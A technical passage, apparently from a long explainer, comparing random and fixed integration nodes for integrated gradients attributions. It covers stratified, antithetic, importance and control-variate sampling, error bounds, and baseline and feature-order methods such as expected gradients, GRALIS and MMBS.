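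| Chebyshev | σ² | 1.33 million | 66.3 million |
| Median-of-means | σ² | 6.36 million | 14.8 million |
| Normal approximation | σ² (no guarantee) | 255,000 | 718,000 |

At δ = 0.05, the median-of-means bound requires almost five times as many nodes as Chebyshev's inequality does for the plain average. It requires fewer nodes only when δ is below about 0.006.

Even a better estimator would need many random nodes here. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey includes a proof that compares two distributions that are almost always zero, except that one occasionally takes a large positive value and the other an equally large negative one. A sample of all zeros could come from either, so no estimator can be right about both. With a variance of 166, this argument implies that no method relying on the variance alone can guarantee an error of 0.05 at δ = 0.05 with fewer than about 199,000 random nodes.

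The normal approximation gets close to that number because it has no guarantee at any finite m. With 255,000 nodes, about 3,000 land near the peak, and the approximation is good. With 50 nodes, more than half of the runs miss the peak, and the approximation fails in all of those.

### How rough are the gradients of trained networks?

The steep sigmoid is an extreme case of saturation, where the output rises over a short part of the line and then stays almost constant. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how common this is on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In Inception-v3, the score for the correct class completed 90% of its rise by an average of α = 0.28. In two other image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the averages were 0.38 and 0.49. These rises are much wider than the sigmoid's 0.012, and 50 random nodes would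 almost never miss one entirely.

The gradients also don't vanish once the score levels off. In an example from Inception-v3, their overall size spiked during the rise and then stayed well above zero. Miglani and colleagues computed separate attributions for the parts of the line before and after the 90% point. The later part accounts for a tenth of the change in output, yet its attributions were larger overall than the earlier part's, by a factor of 2.5 for Inception-v3 and over 1.7 for the other two networks. This is possible because large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel in the sum, as in the two-feature example above.

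The gradient behaves differently when the explained output is a probability instead of a raw score. If we ignore the effect of the other classes, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the raw score by S · (1 − S), where S is the probability of the class. This factor approaches zero as S approaches 1, so it shrinks the gradient on the saturated part of the path and concentrates the attribution where S rises. The gradient of the steep sigmoid has the same factor.

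In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of cancellation. For one photograph, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, while the gradient remained large, with a length about ten times the slope of the output along the line. They also found images very close to the line with much higher or lower scores, which implies steep gradients nearby. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests that this happens because the straight line brings in fine detail at the same rate as broad shapes, and image networks are very sensitive to fine detail.

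But large gradients aren't necessarily hard to integrate. The difficulty comes from variation along the line, and a constant gradient of 250 needs only one node. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of the line tend to point in similar directions, which favours fixed nodes. Their measurements combine all pixels, so they don't give R or σ for any single pixel.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models with a zero baseline, the gradients are large at low α, near the baseline, and dominate the integral. Normalisation layers probably contribute to this, because they divide a vector by its own size, with a small constant added inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, the layer magnifies small changes near zero about 316 times. Evenly spaced nodes or a small random sample could easily miss most of such a peak.

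Some trained networks are much smoother. In the hurricane case study of *GNN-VIEW*, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature, and the paper suggests eight steps for users with a local graphics processor.

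## Can random nodes be placed so that they beat fixed ones?

Random nodes can beat fixed ones, though rarely by enough to matter for an attribution. Drawing one node in each of ten equal subintervals, instead of ten nodes anywhere on the line, reduces the standard error on feature 1 from 0.19 to 0.021. The midpoint rule's error is still smaller, at 0.0017. Drawing a symmetric pair of nodes in each of five subintervals gives a standard error of 0.0027, and with 26 or more evaluations, such pairs beat the midpoint rule. The pairs lose this advantage if the path gradient has jumps, as in ReLU networks.

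### Stratified sampling

One way to place random nodes is to divide [0, 1] into m equal subintervals, draw one node α_j uniformly from each, and average the m gradients. This estimate is unbiased because the expected value of g(α_j) is the average of g over subinterval j, and the mean of these m averages is the integral.

The variance σ² of g at a uniformly random node has two parts, the variance within the subintervals and the variance between their averages. Both contribute to the error of plain random sampling. Stratified sampling removes the second part because it places exactly one node in each subinterval. *Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling* (2026) proves this for an integral over the time between two events. Stratified sampling is therefore never less accurate than plain sampling with the same m. Chopin, Wang and Gerber (2025) point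 out in *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees* that splitting a subinterval in two never increases the variance, so it makes sense to use as many subintervals as nodes.

If g is smooth, it is nearly a straight line with slope g'(c_j) around the centre c_j of a short subinterval. A uniform draw from an interval of width 1/m has variance 1/(12m²), so g(α_j) has variance of about g'(c_j)²/(12m²). The draws are independent, and therefore

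Var(ḡ) ≈ (1/m²) · Σ_j g'(c_j)²/(12m²) ≈ (1/(12m³)) · ∫₀¹ g'(α)² dα

For feature 1, g' is 4α and the integral of its square is 16/3. The variance is 4/(9m³), which gives the standard error of 0.021 for m = 10. Ten times as many nodes make the standard error about 32 times smaller. The error is largest when every node falls at the right end of its subinterval, which is the right-endpoint rule, with an error of 0.103. Ten plain random nodes could all fall near α = 1, giving an error of about 1.33.

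A drawback of stratification is that a single run gives no standard error, since the variation of g within a subinterval can't be estimated from one node. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, recommends repeating the whole estimate with independent draws, ten times by default, and estimating the standard error from the spread of the results. With a fixed budget, R repetitions make the stratified standard error R times larger, because each repetition has only m/R subintervals. Drawing two nodes in each of m/2 subintervals only doubles the standard error. If d_j is the difference between the two gradients in subinterval j, the estimated variance is Σ d_j²/m².

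### Antithetic pairs

An antithetic pair consists of a uniformly random α and its mirror image 1 − α. Since 1 − α is also uniform on [0, 1], the average over m/2 pairs is unbiased.

To find its variance, split g into an even part, (g(α) + g(1 − α))/2, and an odd part, (g(α) − g(1 − α))/2. The average of g over a pair equals the even part because the odd part cancels. The variance is therefore 2 · Var(even)/m, compared with (Var(even) + Var(odd))/m for plain sampling. For feature 1, the even part has variance 0.022 and the odd part 0.333, so five pairs have a standard error of 0.067. Plain sampling's standard error is almost three times as large, but the error still shrinks as 1/√m with either method.

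Pairs do worse than independent nodes when the even part varies more than the odd part. The gradient of the previous section's steep sigmoid is symmetric about α = 1/2, so it has the same value at both nodes of a pair, and the variance doubles. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) tested paired camera positions for training a 3D scene with gradients from an image model. Two paired cameras were no better than two independent ones, with a variance ratio of 1.04 to 1.26, well within the spread between scenes.

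Pairs are more effective inside subintervals. Chopin and Gerber (2022), in *Higher-order Monte Carlo through cubic stratification*, describe a 1967 estimator by Haber that draws a random offset u in each of m/2 subintervals and evaluates g at c + u and c − u. The slope cancels, leaving

(g(c + u) + g(c − u))/2 ≈ g(c) + ½ · g''(c) · u²

The variance of u² over a subinterval of width 2/m is (2/m)⁴/180, so the estimate's variance is about 2∫g''²/(45m⁵). For feature 1, the standard error with ten evaluations is 0.0027. This error shrinks as m^(−5/2), faster than the midpoint rule's m^(−2), and with 100 evaluations it is half the midpoint error. Two Gauss–Legendre nodes still give a smaller error than either method.

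### A grid with one random shift

Another option is to shift m evenly spaced nodes by the same random amount U, with nodes that pass 1 re-entering at 0. Owen traces this method to Cranley and Patterson (1976). Each node on its own is uniform on [0, 1], so the estimate is unbiased.

But the nodes share one shift, so their errors don't cancel. If g rises along the line, a shift to the right makes the estimate too high in every subinterval. The standard error is about |g(1) − g(0)|/(m√12), or 0.058 for feature 1 with ten nodes. Shifted nodes can also be much less accurate than independent nodes. The earlier path gradient repeats every tenth of the line, so it is either 2 at all ten shifted nodes or 0 at all ten. The standard error is then 1, compared with 0.32 for ten independent nodes.

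For smooth integrands, Owen gives a variance of order close to 1/m² for shifts and 1/m³ for scrambling, a more thorough randomisation. When there is one variable and the number of nodes is a power of two, fully nested scrambling is the same as stratified sampling.

The table compares these estimates on feature 1 and on the path gradient with one jump, at α = 1/3.

| Nodes | Feature 1, m = 10 | Feature 1, m = 100 | One jump, m = 10 | One jump, m = 100 |
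|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 0.19 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.047 |
| Antithetic pairs | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| Shifted grid | 0.058 | 0.0058 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| Stratified | 0.021 | 0.00067 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| Pairs in subintervals | 0.0027 | 0.0000084 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| Midpoint (error) | 0.0017 | 0.000017 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more nodes where the gradient is large and gives each of them less weight. If q is the density of the draws, the estimate is

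(1/m) · Σ_k g(α_k)/q(α_k)

If m nodes αᵢ are drawn independently from a density q, the average of g(αᵢ)/q(αᵢ) has expected value ∫ (g/q) · q dα = ∫ g dα, provided that q is positive wherever g is not zero. Its variance is (∫ g²/q dα − μ²)/m, where μ is the exact integral. A good q reduces the constant in the standard error but leaves the 1/√m rate unchanged.

The best density q is proportional to |g|. For feature 1, this gives q = 3α², so g/q equals 2/3 at every node and a single node gives the exact answer. But finding this density requires knowing the integral. A rougher guess, q = 2α, gives a standard error of 0.075 with ten nodes.

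On the steep sigmoid, suppose the user knows where the peak is and takes half the draws from the region 0.012 wide around it. About 1,200 nodes then give a standard error of 0.05, compared with 66,000 for plain sampling. The largest value of g/q is about 6 instead of 250, so the number of nodes Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability falls from 46 million to about 26,000. Stratified sampling reaches the same standard error with about 1,000 nodes, and the user doesn't need to know where the peak is. The midpoint rule needs about 315 nodes for an error of 0.05.

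A density that works well for one feature can work badly for another. In the earlier example with path gradients 2α and 2 − 2α, the density q = 2α gives the first feature's estimate zero variance. For the second feature, g/q is 1/α − 1, which has infinite variance. Mixing q half and half with the uniform density prevents this, because g divided by the mixed density is at most 2g. With 150,528 features, any density is a compromise, and most features probably gain little.

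Fixed nodes should be placed where the gradient changes rather than where it is large. For stratified sampling with unequal subintervals, where each gradient is weighted by the width of its subinterval, the best density of subintervals is proportional to √|g'|. The same density is best for the left-endpoint rule, so the node positions that Swain and Singhi compute could be used as the subinterval boundaries for stratified sampling.

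### Control variates

A control variate is a function h that resembles g and has a known integral. The estimate adds that integral to the sampled average of the difference:

∫₀¹ h(α) dα + (1/m) · Σ_k [g(α_k) − h(α_k)]

The average of g − h over m random points has expected value ∫g − ∫h, so adding ∫h gives an unbiased estimate of ∫g for any h chosen in advance, with variance Var(g − h)/m. For feature 1, the straight line h = 2α agrees with g at both ends and has integral 1. Evaluating g at those two points determines the line, and eight random evaluations estimate the remainder, ∫(g − h), with a standard error of 0.053.

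The slope of the output along the line can serve as a control variate for integrated gradients, because its exact integral, F(x) − F(x'), takes only two forward passes to compute. The corrected attribution of feature i is the sampled attribution minus b_i times the completeness gap, where b_i is the covariance of (x_i − x_i') · g_i with the slope, divided by the variance of the slope. In the three-node example, the attributions add up to 1.1 instead of 1 and b_1 is 2/3, so the correction changes feature 1's estimate from 0.733 to 0.667, the exact value.

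That result is perfect because g_1 is an exact multiple of the slope. In general, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the feature's gradient and the slope. The gradients of most pixels in a photograph probably correlate weakly with the slope, so the correction would reduce their variance only slightly. In practice, the user has to estimate b_i from the same nodes, which introduces a small bias. Because the b_i add up to 1, the corrected attributions always have a completeness gap of zero, so the gap can't be used to check them. The correction appears to be untested on attributions.

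### ReLU networks

Suppose that g has K jumps of size J, each in a separate subinterval, and is constant otherwise. If a jump lies a fraction p of the way along its subinterval, the random node falls before it with probability p and after it with probability 1 − p. The variance of g(α_j) is then J² · p(1 − p), which is at most J²/4. Adding this up over the K subintervals and dividing by m² gives

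standard error ≤ J√K/(2m)

With the midpoint rule, each jump contributes an error of at most J/(2m). In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and total KJ/(2m). For 100 jumps, this total is ten times the upper bound on the stratified standard error.

This worst case is unlikely in a trained network. If the positions of the jumps are unrelated to the nodes, the midpoint error from each jump is equally likely to be anywhere between −J/(2m) and J/(2m), and the typical total error is J√K/(m√12). Under the same assumption, p(1 − p) averages 1/6, which gives a stratified standard error of J√K/(m√6). For 100 jumps and 200 nodes, the typical midpoint error is 0.014J and the stratified standard error is 0.020J. For most ReLU networks, I therefore expect stratified sampling to have an error about 40% larger than the midpoint rule, though it is safer when the jumps and nodes align badly.

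With thousands of jumps, many share a subinterval. If their signs are also random, the 40% difference remains. But several jumps of the same sign in one subinterval act more like one large jump, so the limit J√K/(2m) no longer holds.

Antithetic pairs inside subintervals don't help with jumps. They need subintervals twice as wide, and their variance, averaged over all positions of a jump, equals that of ordinary stratified sampling. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that antithetic sampling usually achieves little for discontinuous functions.

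### What randomness can gain in theory

*Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2014) surveys results that go back to Bakhvalov in 1959. For functions of one variable with k bounded derivatives, the best fixed rule has a worst-case error of order m^(−k). The best randomised method has a standard error of order m^(−k−1/2), so randomness improves the exponent by one half.

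A rule that uses k derivatives has an error of order m^(−k−1) in each of m subintervals. For any fixed nodes, there is a function for which all these errors have the same sign, so they add up to order m^(−k). Independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about √m times the size of one error, which is of order m^(−k−1/2).

If we know only that |g'| ≤ 1, the midpoint rule guarantees an error of at most 1/(4m), and no other fixed rule can guarantee less. Stratified sampling has a standard error of at most 1/(√12 · m^(3/2)). With 100 nodes, these limits are 0.0025 and 0.00029. Feature 1 is consistent with this comparison because its second derivative is also bounded, which makes its midpoint error much smaller than the slope-based guarantee.

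Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, construct a method that achieves the extra half for any degree of smoothness. They want to know how much a function f changes between two points u and v when only its gradients are available. They integrate the slope of f along the segment from u to v, which is the same integral that makes attributions add up. Their method also works for a single feature's path gradient if that gradient is smooth enough:

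1. Divide [0, 1] into n equal subintervals.
2. In each, fit a polynomial P_j of degree p − 1 through p evenly spaced values of g, and integrate it exactly.
3. Draw one random node U_j in each subinterval and add (g(U_j) − P_j(U_j))/n to the total.

The expected value of the third step's correction is the integral of g − P_j over the subinterval, so the correction removes the polynomial's error on average. The method combines a control variate with stratified sampling. If the derivative of g of order p − 1 is Lipschitz, the polynomials alone have an error of order n^(−p), and the random correction improves this to n^(−p−1/2). When p = 1, the polynomials are constants that cancel out, and the method is ordinary stratified sampling.

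For feature 1, fitting a straight line on each of five subintervals takes 11 evaluations, six for the lines and five for the corrections, and gives a standard error of 0.0027. With 11 evaluations, the trapezoid rule has an error of 0.0033 and the midpoint rule has an error of 0.0014.

The extra half matters more in Zhou and colleagues' application, which requires many integrals. For smooth functions of two variables, they need ε^(−4/3) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to find a point where the gradient is shorter than ε. Deterministic methods that use only gradients need about ε^(−2).

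Sharp changes in g reduce the gain. Heinrich and Novak's *Optimal Summation and Integration by Deterministic, Randomized, and Quantum Algorithms* also gives rates for functions where only the integral of |g^(k)|^p is bounded. The gain is still one half for p of at least 2, but for smaller p it is 1 − 1/p, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. As a ramp narrows towards a jump, this integral stays bounded only for p = 1. This is consistent with the table, where the stratified and midpoint errors for a single jump both shrink as 1/m.

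### Hoeffding's inequality with a range for each subinterval

Stratified nodes are independent but have different distributions, because each comes from its own subinterval. Hoeffding's inequality still applies. Its proof uses independence to split the expectation of a product into m factors, and then limits each factor by its own range. Let R_j be the range of g on subinterval j. Then

P(|ḡ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2m²ε² / Σ_j R_j²)

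If every R_j equals the full range R, this inequality is the usual one for plain sampling. But a continuous g changes little within a short subinterval. If |g'| ≤ L, each R_j is at most L/m, so the sum of squares is at most L²/m instead of mR². The error bound then shrinks as m^(−3/2).

For feature 1, knowing the exact ranges on the subintervals reduces the number of nodes needed for an error of at most 0.05 from 2,952 to 16. The table shows how many nodes are needed when less is known. The error bound holds with 95% probability in the random rows and with certainty in the midpoint rows.

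| Method | What the user knows | Error 0.05 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | g is in [0, 2] | 2,952 | 73,778 | 7.4 million |
| Stratified | \|g'\| ≤ 4 | 23 | 67 | 310 |
| Midpoint | \|g'\| ≤ 4 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Midpoint | \|g''\| ≤ 4 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

If only a bound on the slope is known, stratified sampling can guarantee an error of 0.001 with less than a third as many nodes as the midpoint rule. The midpoint rule needs fewer nodes than stratified sampling when a bound on the second derivative is also known.

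For the ReLU case with K separate jumps, the sum of squares is KJ², so with 95% probability the error is at most 1.36 · J√K/m. The sharper inequality doesn't help a user who knows only the overall range. Network bounds computed separately on short pieces of the line would give the R_j, if they are tight enough.

Zhou and colleagues apply the inequality conditionally because their algorithm chooses each new segment based on earlier random results, so the integrals are not independent. Given those results, the segment is fixed and the new draws are independent. Their version uses the ranges of g − P_j, which are smaller than those of g when the polynomials fit well.

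The gain from randomness also depends on the allowed failure probability δ. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the random correction improves on the polynomials by a factor of order √(n/ln(2/δ)). When ln(1/δ) exceeds the number of evaluations, *Optimal confidence for Monte Carlo integration of smooth functions* (2018) uses deterministic quadrature instead.

### Tests on attributions

There seems to be no published test of stratified, antithetic or shifted values of α for plain integrated gradients. The closest evidence on stratified sampling comes from *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026), which attributes a video model's behaviour to its training examples. Its scores average gradients over random time steps and noise. For budgets of 2 to 500 samples, uniform sampling needed more than 1.5 times as much computation to match the influence rankings from stratified sampling,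 and more than 1.25 times as much to match its variance. These gains are far smaller than the 80-fold reduction in variance on feature 1 with ten nodes, probably because stratification leaves most of the randomness from the noise in place.

Researchers have also applied these methods to Shapley values, using them to choose features instead of values of α. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) includes a stratified method that groups a feature's contributions by its position in the random order. *GRALIS* discusses antithetic pairs of orders.

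The published tests of better node placement for integrated gradients use fixed nodes. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) found that uneven spacing needed fewer steps than even spacing at every tolerance tested for the completeness gap. Tightening the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.005 increased the running time 3.3-fold with even spacing and 2.3- to 2.5-fold with uneven spacing. If running time is proportional to the number of steps, m, the gap with even spacing shrank only slightly faster than 1/m.

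## When should path points be sampled together with baselines or features?

Random path points make sense when the attribution is an average over many baselines or feature orderings, because the user has to sample those anyway. For a fixed number of independent path points, using one point per baseline gives the smallest error. In the example below, 100 baselines with one point each give a standard error of 0.059, while a single baseline with 100 points gives 0.113. Spreading the 100 points evenly over the path, still with one per baseline, lowers the error to 0.011.

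### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced, averages integrated gradients over many baselines instead of relying on one. The baselines usually come from the training data. This gives an average over x' of an average over α, and the two merge into one:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x_i') · ∂F/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x'))]

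Here x' is a random baseline and α is uniform on [0, 1]. To estimate EG_i, the user averages the expression in brackets over many draws, each with a new baseline and a new α. The exact attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

For a photograph with 150,528 features, averaging over baselines as well as path points gives an integral over 150,529 variables. No grid can cover that many, so the usual argument for Monte Carlo applies, although it fails for a single baseline. Fixed nodes are still practical when the list of baselines is short, as with the 128 reference prompts of Achara and colleagues. But with 10,000 training examples as baselines and 50 nodes for each, one explanation would take 500,000 gradient evaluations.

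The method's inventors wanted to compute attributions quickly enough to use them during training, where they penalised a model for, say, giving neighbouring pixels very different attributions. Integrated gradients would have added hundreds of gradient evaluations to every training step. The inventors found that one draw per training example was enough, because the noise averages out over many steps. They used the other examples in the same batch as baselines to avoid loading extra data. For the attribution maps in their figures, they used 100 draws.

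The noise doesn't average out completely in training, because the penalties aren't linear in the attributions. For example, if the penalty is the square of an attribution, the expected penalty from one draw is the square of the exact attribution plus the variance of the one-draw estimate. Training therefore also discourages gradients that vary between baselines or along the path. This may be harmless or even useful, but it differs from penalising the exact attribution.

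GradientSHAP is almost the same method, but Captum's version can also add random noise to the input, an option that is off by default. Adding noise changes the quantity being estimated, because the result is then an average over noisy copies of the input. The manual page *Expected Gradients* for the R package innsight treats "GradientSHAP" and "expected gradients" as synonyms.

Captum's *Algorithms comparison matrix* describes GradientSHAP as an approximation to SHAP values, but more draws don't necessarily improve that approximation. With a single baseline, the estimates converge to the integrated gradients values. In the running example, F = x_1² · x_2, these are 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

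### How to divide a budget between baselines and path points

Suppose the user draws B baselines and K independent path points for each, which takes BK gradient evaluations. Two variances determine the error:

- V_between is the variance of the exact integrated gradients attribution from one baseline to another.
- V_within is the variance of (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α) along the path from one baseline, averaged over baselines.

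For a given baseline, the average over K points has the exact attribution as its expected value and a variance that averages V_within/K. The law of total variance adds the variation between baselines, which gives V_between + V_within/K for each baseline. Averaging over B independent baselines divides this by B:

Var = V_between/B + V_within/(BK)

With a fixed budget M = BK, this equals (K · V_between + V_within)/M. The first term grows with K and the second does not depend on it, so K = 1 is the best choice unless V_between is zero, in which case K makes no difference.

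The rule assumes that a new baseline requires no computation beyond its gradient evaluations. If producing each baseline takes as much computation as c gradient evaluations, perhaps because it comes from a generative model, the best K is about √(c · V_within/V_between), or 1 if this value is below 1.

#### When the path points are not independent

Paired, stratified or fixed path points can change the answer, because they reduce the path error faster than independent points do. Suppose the running example has random baselines (0, u), where u is uniform on [0, 1]. For a given u, the path gradient of feature 1 is 2α · (u + α(1 − u)), and the feature's exact attribution is 2/3 + u/3, which averages 5/6 over the baselines. V_between is 0.0093 and V_within is 0.341, so nearly all the variance comes from the path. The table shows the standard error for 100 gradient evaluations.

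| Path points | Baselines | Points per baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 100 | 0.113 |
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 0.066 |
| Independent | 100 | 1 | 0.059 |
| One in each quarter of the path | 25 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Antithetic pair, α and 1 − α | 50 | 2 | 0.018 |
| Two Gauss–Legendre nodes | 50 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Stratified across baselines | 100 | 1 | 0.011 |

Let V_pair be the variance left after averaging the two points of a pair for a given baseline. Using pairs halves the number of baselines, so it reduces the estimate's variance when 2 · (V_between + V_pair) is less than V_between + V_within. Independent points never meet this condition, because their V_pair is V_within/2. Antithetic points meet it easily here, since their V_pair is only 0.0074.

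In the last row, the user draws 100 stratified values of α and gives each its own random baseline. Stratifying removes almost all the variation due to α alone. The remaining variance, 0.011 in this example, is the variance between baselines at the same α, averaged over α. The method needs no more gradient evaluations than ordinary expected gradients and only one extra line of code, but the user has to choose the number of draws in advance.

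Several accurate fixed nodes per baseline can still do better if different baselines have their large gradients at different places on the path. The variance between baselines at the same α is then much larger than V_between. With K nodes that integrate each path almost exactly, the variance of the estimate is K · V_between/M, so fixed nodes do better if K · V_between is smaller than the variance between baselines at the same α.

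None of these schemes helps much if V_between is large. If it equals V_within, for example, even perfect integration along every path with no extra computation would only halve the variance. A user can estimate both variances from a pilot run with two independent path points for each of a few dozen baselines. Half the average squared difference between the paired values estimates V_within, and their covariance across baselines estimates V_between.

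### Paths that follow a causal graph

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one path point per baseline works badly. The method uses a known graph of which features cause which. For example, if one gene regulates another, the regulator gets credit for its effect on the model's output through the other gene. The method fits a surrogate model that predicts each feature from its causes, and it treats any change along the path that the surrogate doesn't predict as the feature's own contribution.

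This requires the slope of that remainder with respect to α. Michiels and colleagues estimate the slope from the difference between neighbouring path points, so the result has a bias that shrinks only as 1/K. In ordinary expected gradients, the corresponding slope is x_i − x_i', which a single point gives exactly. They therefore recommend allocating more of the budget to path points and less to baselines.

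The best division follows from adding the squared bias to the variance. If the bias is a/K and the path points leave little other error, the mean squared error is about

a²/K² + K · V_between/M

which is smallest at K = (2a²M/V_between)^(1/3). With eight times the budget, the user should double the number of path points and quadruple the number of baselines. More baselines alone would never remove the bias.

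Michiels and colleagues used synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features to compare taking 100 steps from a zero baseline with taking 10 steps from each of 10 random baselines. The rankings from the random baselines agreed less well with the known causal effects. Michiels and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of steps per baseline, but the baselines changed too, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. At 100 steps, the completeness gap of the causal method was only 0.14 to 0.20% of the output difference, and it roughly halved when the number of steps doubled. That suggests a gap of about 2% at 10 steps, which seems too small to explain much worse rankings, although larger errors in individual features could have cancelled out.

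The bias also looks avoidable. The method already computes the derivatives of its surrogate model, and applying the chain rule to them would give the exact slope at any α. Sampling one random path point per baseline would then give an unbiased estimate for causal paths as well.

Repeating the integration for each baseline is slow. On simulated data for about 2,800 cells with 2,300 to 2,500 genes each, computing the attributions took about eight minutes with a single baseline and over 18 hours with 100 random ones.

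### Sampling the order of the features

Other methods draw a random order in which the features move from baseline to input. The allocation rule applies to them too, with orders in place of baselines.

#### GRALIS

For each random order of the features, *GRALIS* scores them one by one. To score feature i, it moves i and all the features before it in the order together from baseline to input, while the later features stay at the baseline. It averages the gradient for feature i at k midpoint nodes on this path. After m orders, it takes a weighted average of the results, giving more weight to orders in which the features before i move only a short distance.

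The error bound covers the weighted sum before the final division. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

B/√(mδ) + |x_i − x_i'| · D² · T/(24k²)

where B is the largest possible size of a weighted gradient term, D is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, and T is the largest third derivative of F. The first term comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is why it contains 1/√δ instead of a logarithm. Only more orders reduce this term, and only more path nodes reduce the second. The bound for the final attribution is weaker, because it also has to divide by the smallest possible weight and by the square of that weight.

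In the running example, with equal weights and baseline (0, 0), the sampling term is much larger than the midpoint term. For feature 1, B, D and T are all 2. With 30 orders and 10 path nodes, the settings *GRALIS* uses on microscope images of breast tissue, the sampling term is 1.63 for δ = 0.05 and the midpoint term is 0.003. Using 150 orders and two nodes takes the same number of gradient evaluations and halves the total bound, from 1.64 to 0.81. In general, the number of path nodes k that minimises the bound grows only as the fifth root of the gradient-evaluation budget.

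A third error doesn't depend on the budget. Feature 1 gets 0 when it comes first, because x_2 is then still zero, and 2/3 when it comes second, so its average is 1/3. Feature 2 gets 1/6 by the same reasoning, so the attributions add up to 1/2 although the output rises by 1. *GRALIS* proves more generally that, for functions without squares or higher powers of any single feature, an interaction of d features contributes only 1/d of its value to the total when the weights are equal. On the tissue images, the completeness gap was about 0.40, and nobody has measured how much of it more computation could remove.

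The method also needs separate gradients for each feature, because each feature has its own path. With about 25 image regions as features, 30 orders and 10 nodes require about 7,500 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for integrated gradients at the usual default.

#### Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) avoids both the missing credit and the separate paths. It divides each random order into groups of features and moves one group at a time from baseline to input, keeping groups that have already moved at their input values. Within each group, it uses ordinary integrated gradients, so a single gradient covers every feature in the group.

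The number of groups determines what the method estimates. With one group, it estimates integrated gradients, and with one feature per group, it estimates Shapley values. In the running example, the attributions are 2/3 and 1/3 with one group, and 1/2 and 1/2 with two. Drawing more orders reduces the sampling error, but only using more groups brings the result closer to the Shapley values.

Schut and colleagues draw one random path point per group and prove that the estimate is unbiased. The allocation rule also gives one point per group. For feature 1 with two groups, V_between is 1/4 and V_within is 1/6. With 200 gradient evaluations, the standard error is 0.065 for 100 orders with one point per group and 0.082 for 50 orders with two points per group.

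An experiment on 40 Fashion-MNIST images measured how close the method gets to Shapley values, using a direct Shapley estimate from 10,000 random orders as the reference. With eight or more groups and 10,000 orders, the squared error was close to zero relative to the size of the reference map. With one group, the relative error stayed above 1.1, which is worse than the score of 1 that a map of all zeros would get. Most of that error is probably the difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values, because 10,000 draws leave little sampling noise.

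On photographs, one random order for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, took 696 seconds with the direct Shapley method and 0.23 seconds with eight groups. The direct method was too slow to provide a converged reference, so the evidence that eight groups are enough is weaker for photographs.

Schut and colleagues also measured how quickly the classifier's output fell when they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with baseline values. The average output during this deletion was 0.014 for their method and 0.060 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. Their method used 1,024 orders with eight groups, or 8,192 gradient evaluations per image, while integrated gradients used 256. More steps for integrated gradients would probably not have closed the gap, because the two methods estimate different quantities. The result also depends on using the same baseline for attribution and deletion.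 Integrated gradients did better, at 0.080 compared with 0.183, when the attributions used a black baseline and the replacement pixels were white.

### Random baselines on the path itself

Kamalov and colleagues also sample baselines, but only from the line between the original baseline and the input. Their path-sampled integrated gradients estimate a different quantity from the usual attribution, although the method can look like a less noisy way to estimate that attribution.

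Draw s uniformly from [0, 1] and start the path at x' + s(x − x') instead of x'. The attribution of feature i is then

(x_i − x_i') · ∫ₛ¹ g_i(α) dα

The gradient at a given α counts only if s is smaller than α, which happens with probability α. Averaging over s therefore gives

(x_i − x_i') · ∫₀¹ α · g_i(α) dα

The weight on the gradients falls from almost its full value near the input to almost zero near the original baseline. In the running example, the attributions fall from 2/3 to 1/2 and from 1/3 to 1/4. Their total is 3/4, which equals the output at the input minus the average output along the line.

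This integral is over α alone, so fixed nodes are again the better choice, as Kamalov and colleagues showed in their three-variable test. They overestimate the computation the random version requires by assuming that it needs a full path integral for every baseline. One path point per baseline is enough, but the fixed sum still converges faster.

They also argue that the method makes attributions more stable. They model the path gradient as a smooth signal plus independent noise at every point. Weighting the noise by α multiplies its variance by ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3. In 1,000 simulated trials with a linear function, the variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333, and a quadratic and a sigmoid function gave almost the same ratio. The ratios had to agree because they added the same kind of noise to every function's gradients, and the variance of the weighted sum doesn't depend on the function.

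Weighting by α lowers the variance but can increase the noise relative to the attribution. If the gradient is constant, the weighting halves the attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 1/√3, or 58%, of its former value, so the relative noise rises by about 15%. Multiplying every ordinary attribution by 1/2 would reduce the variance to a quarter and leave the relative noise unchanged.

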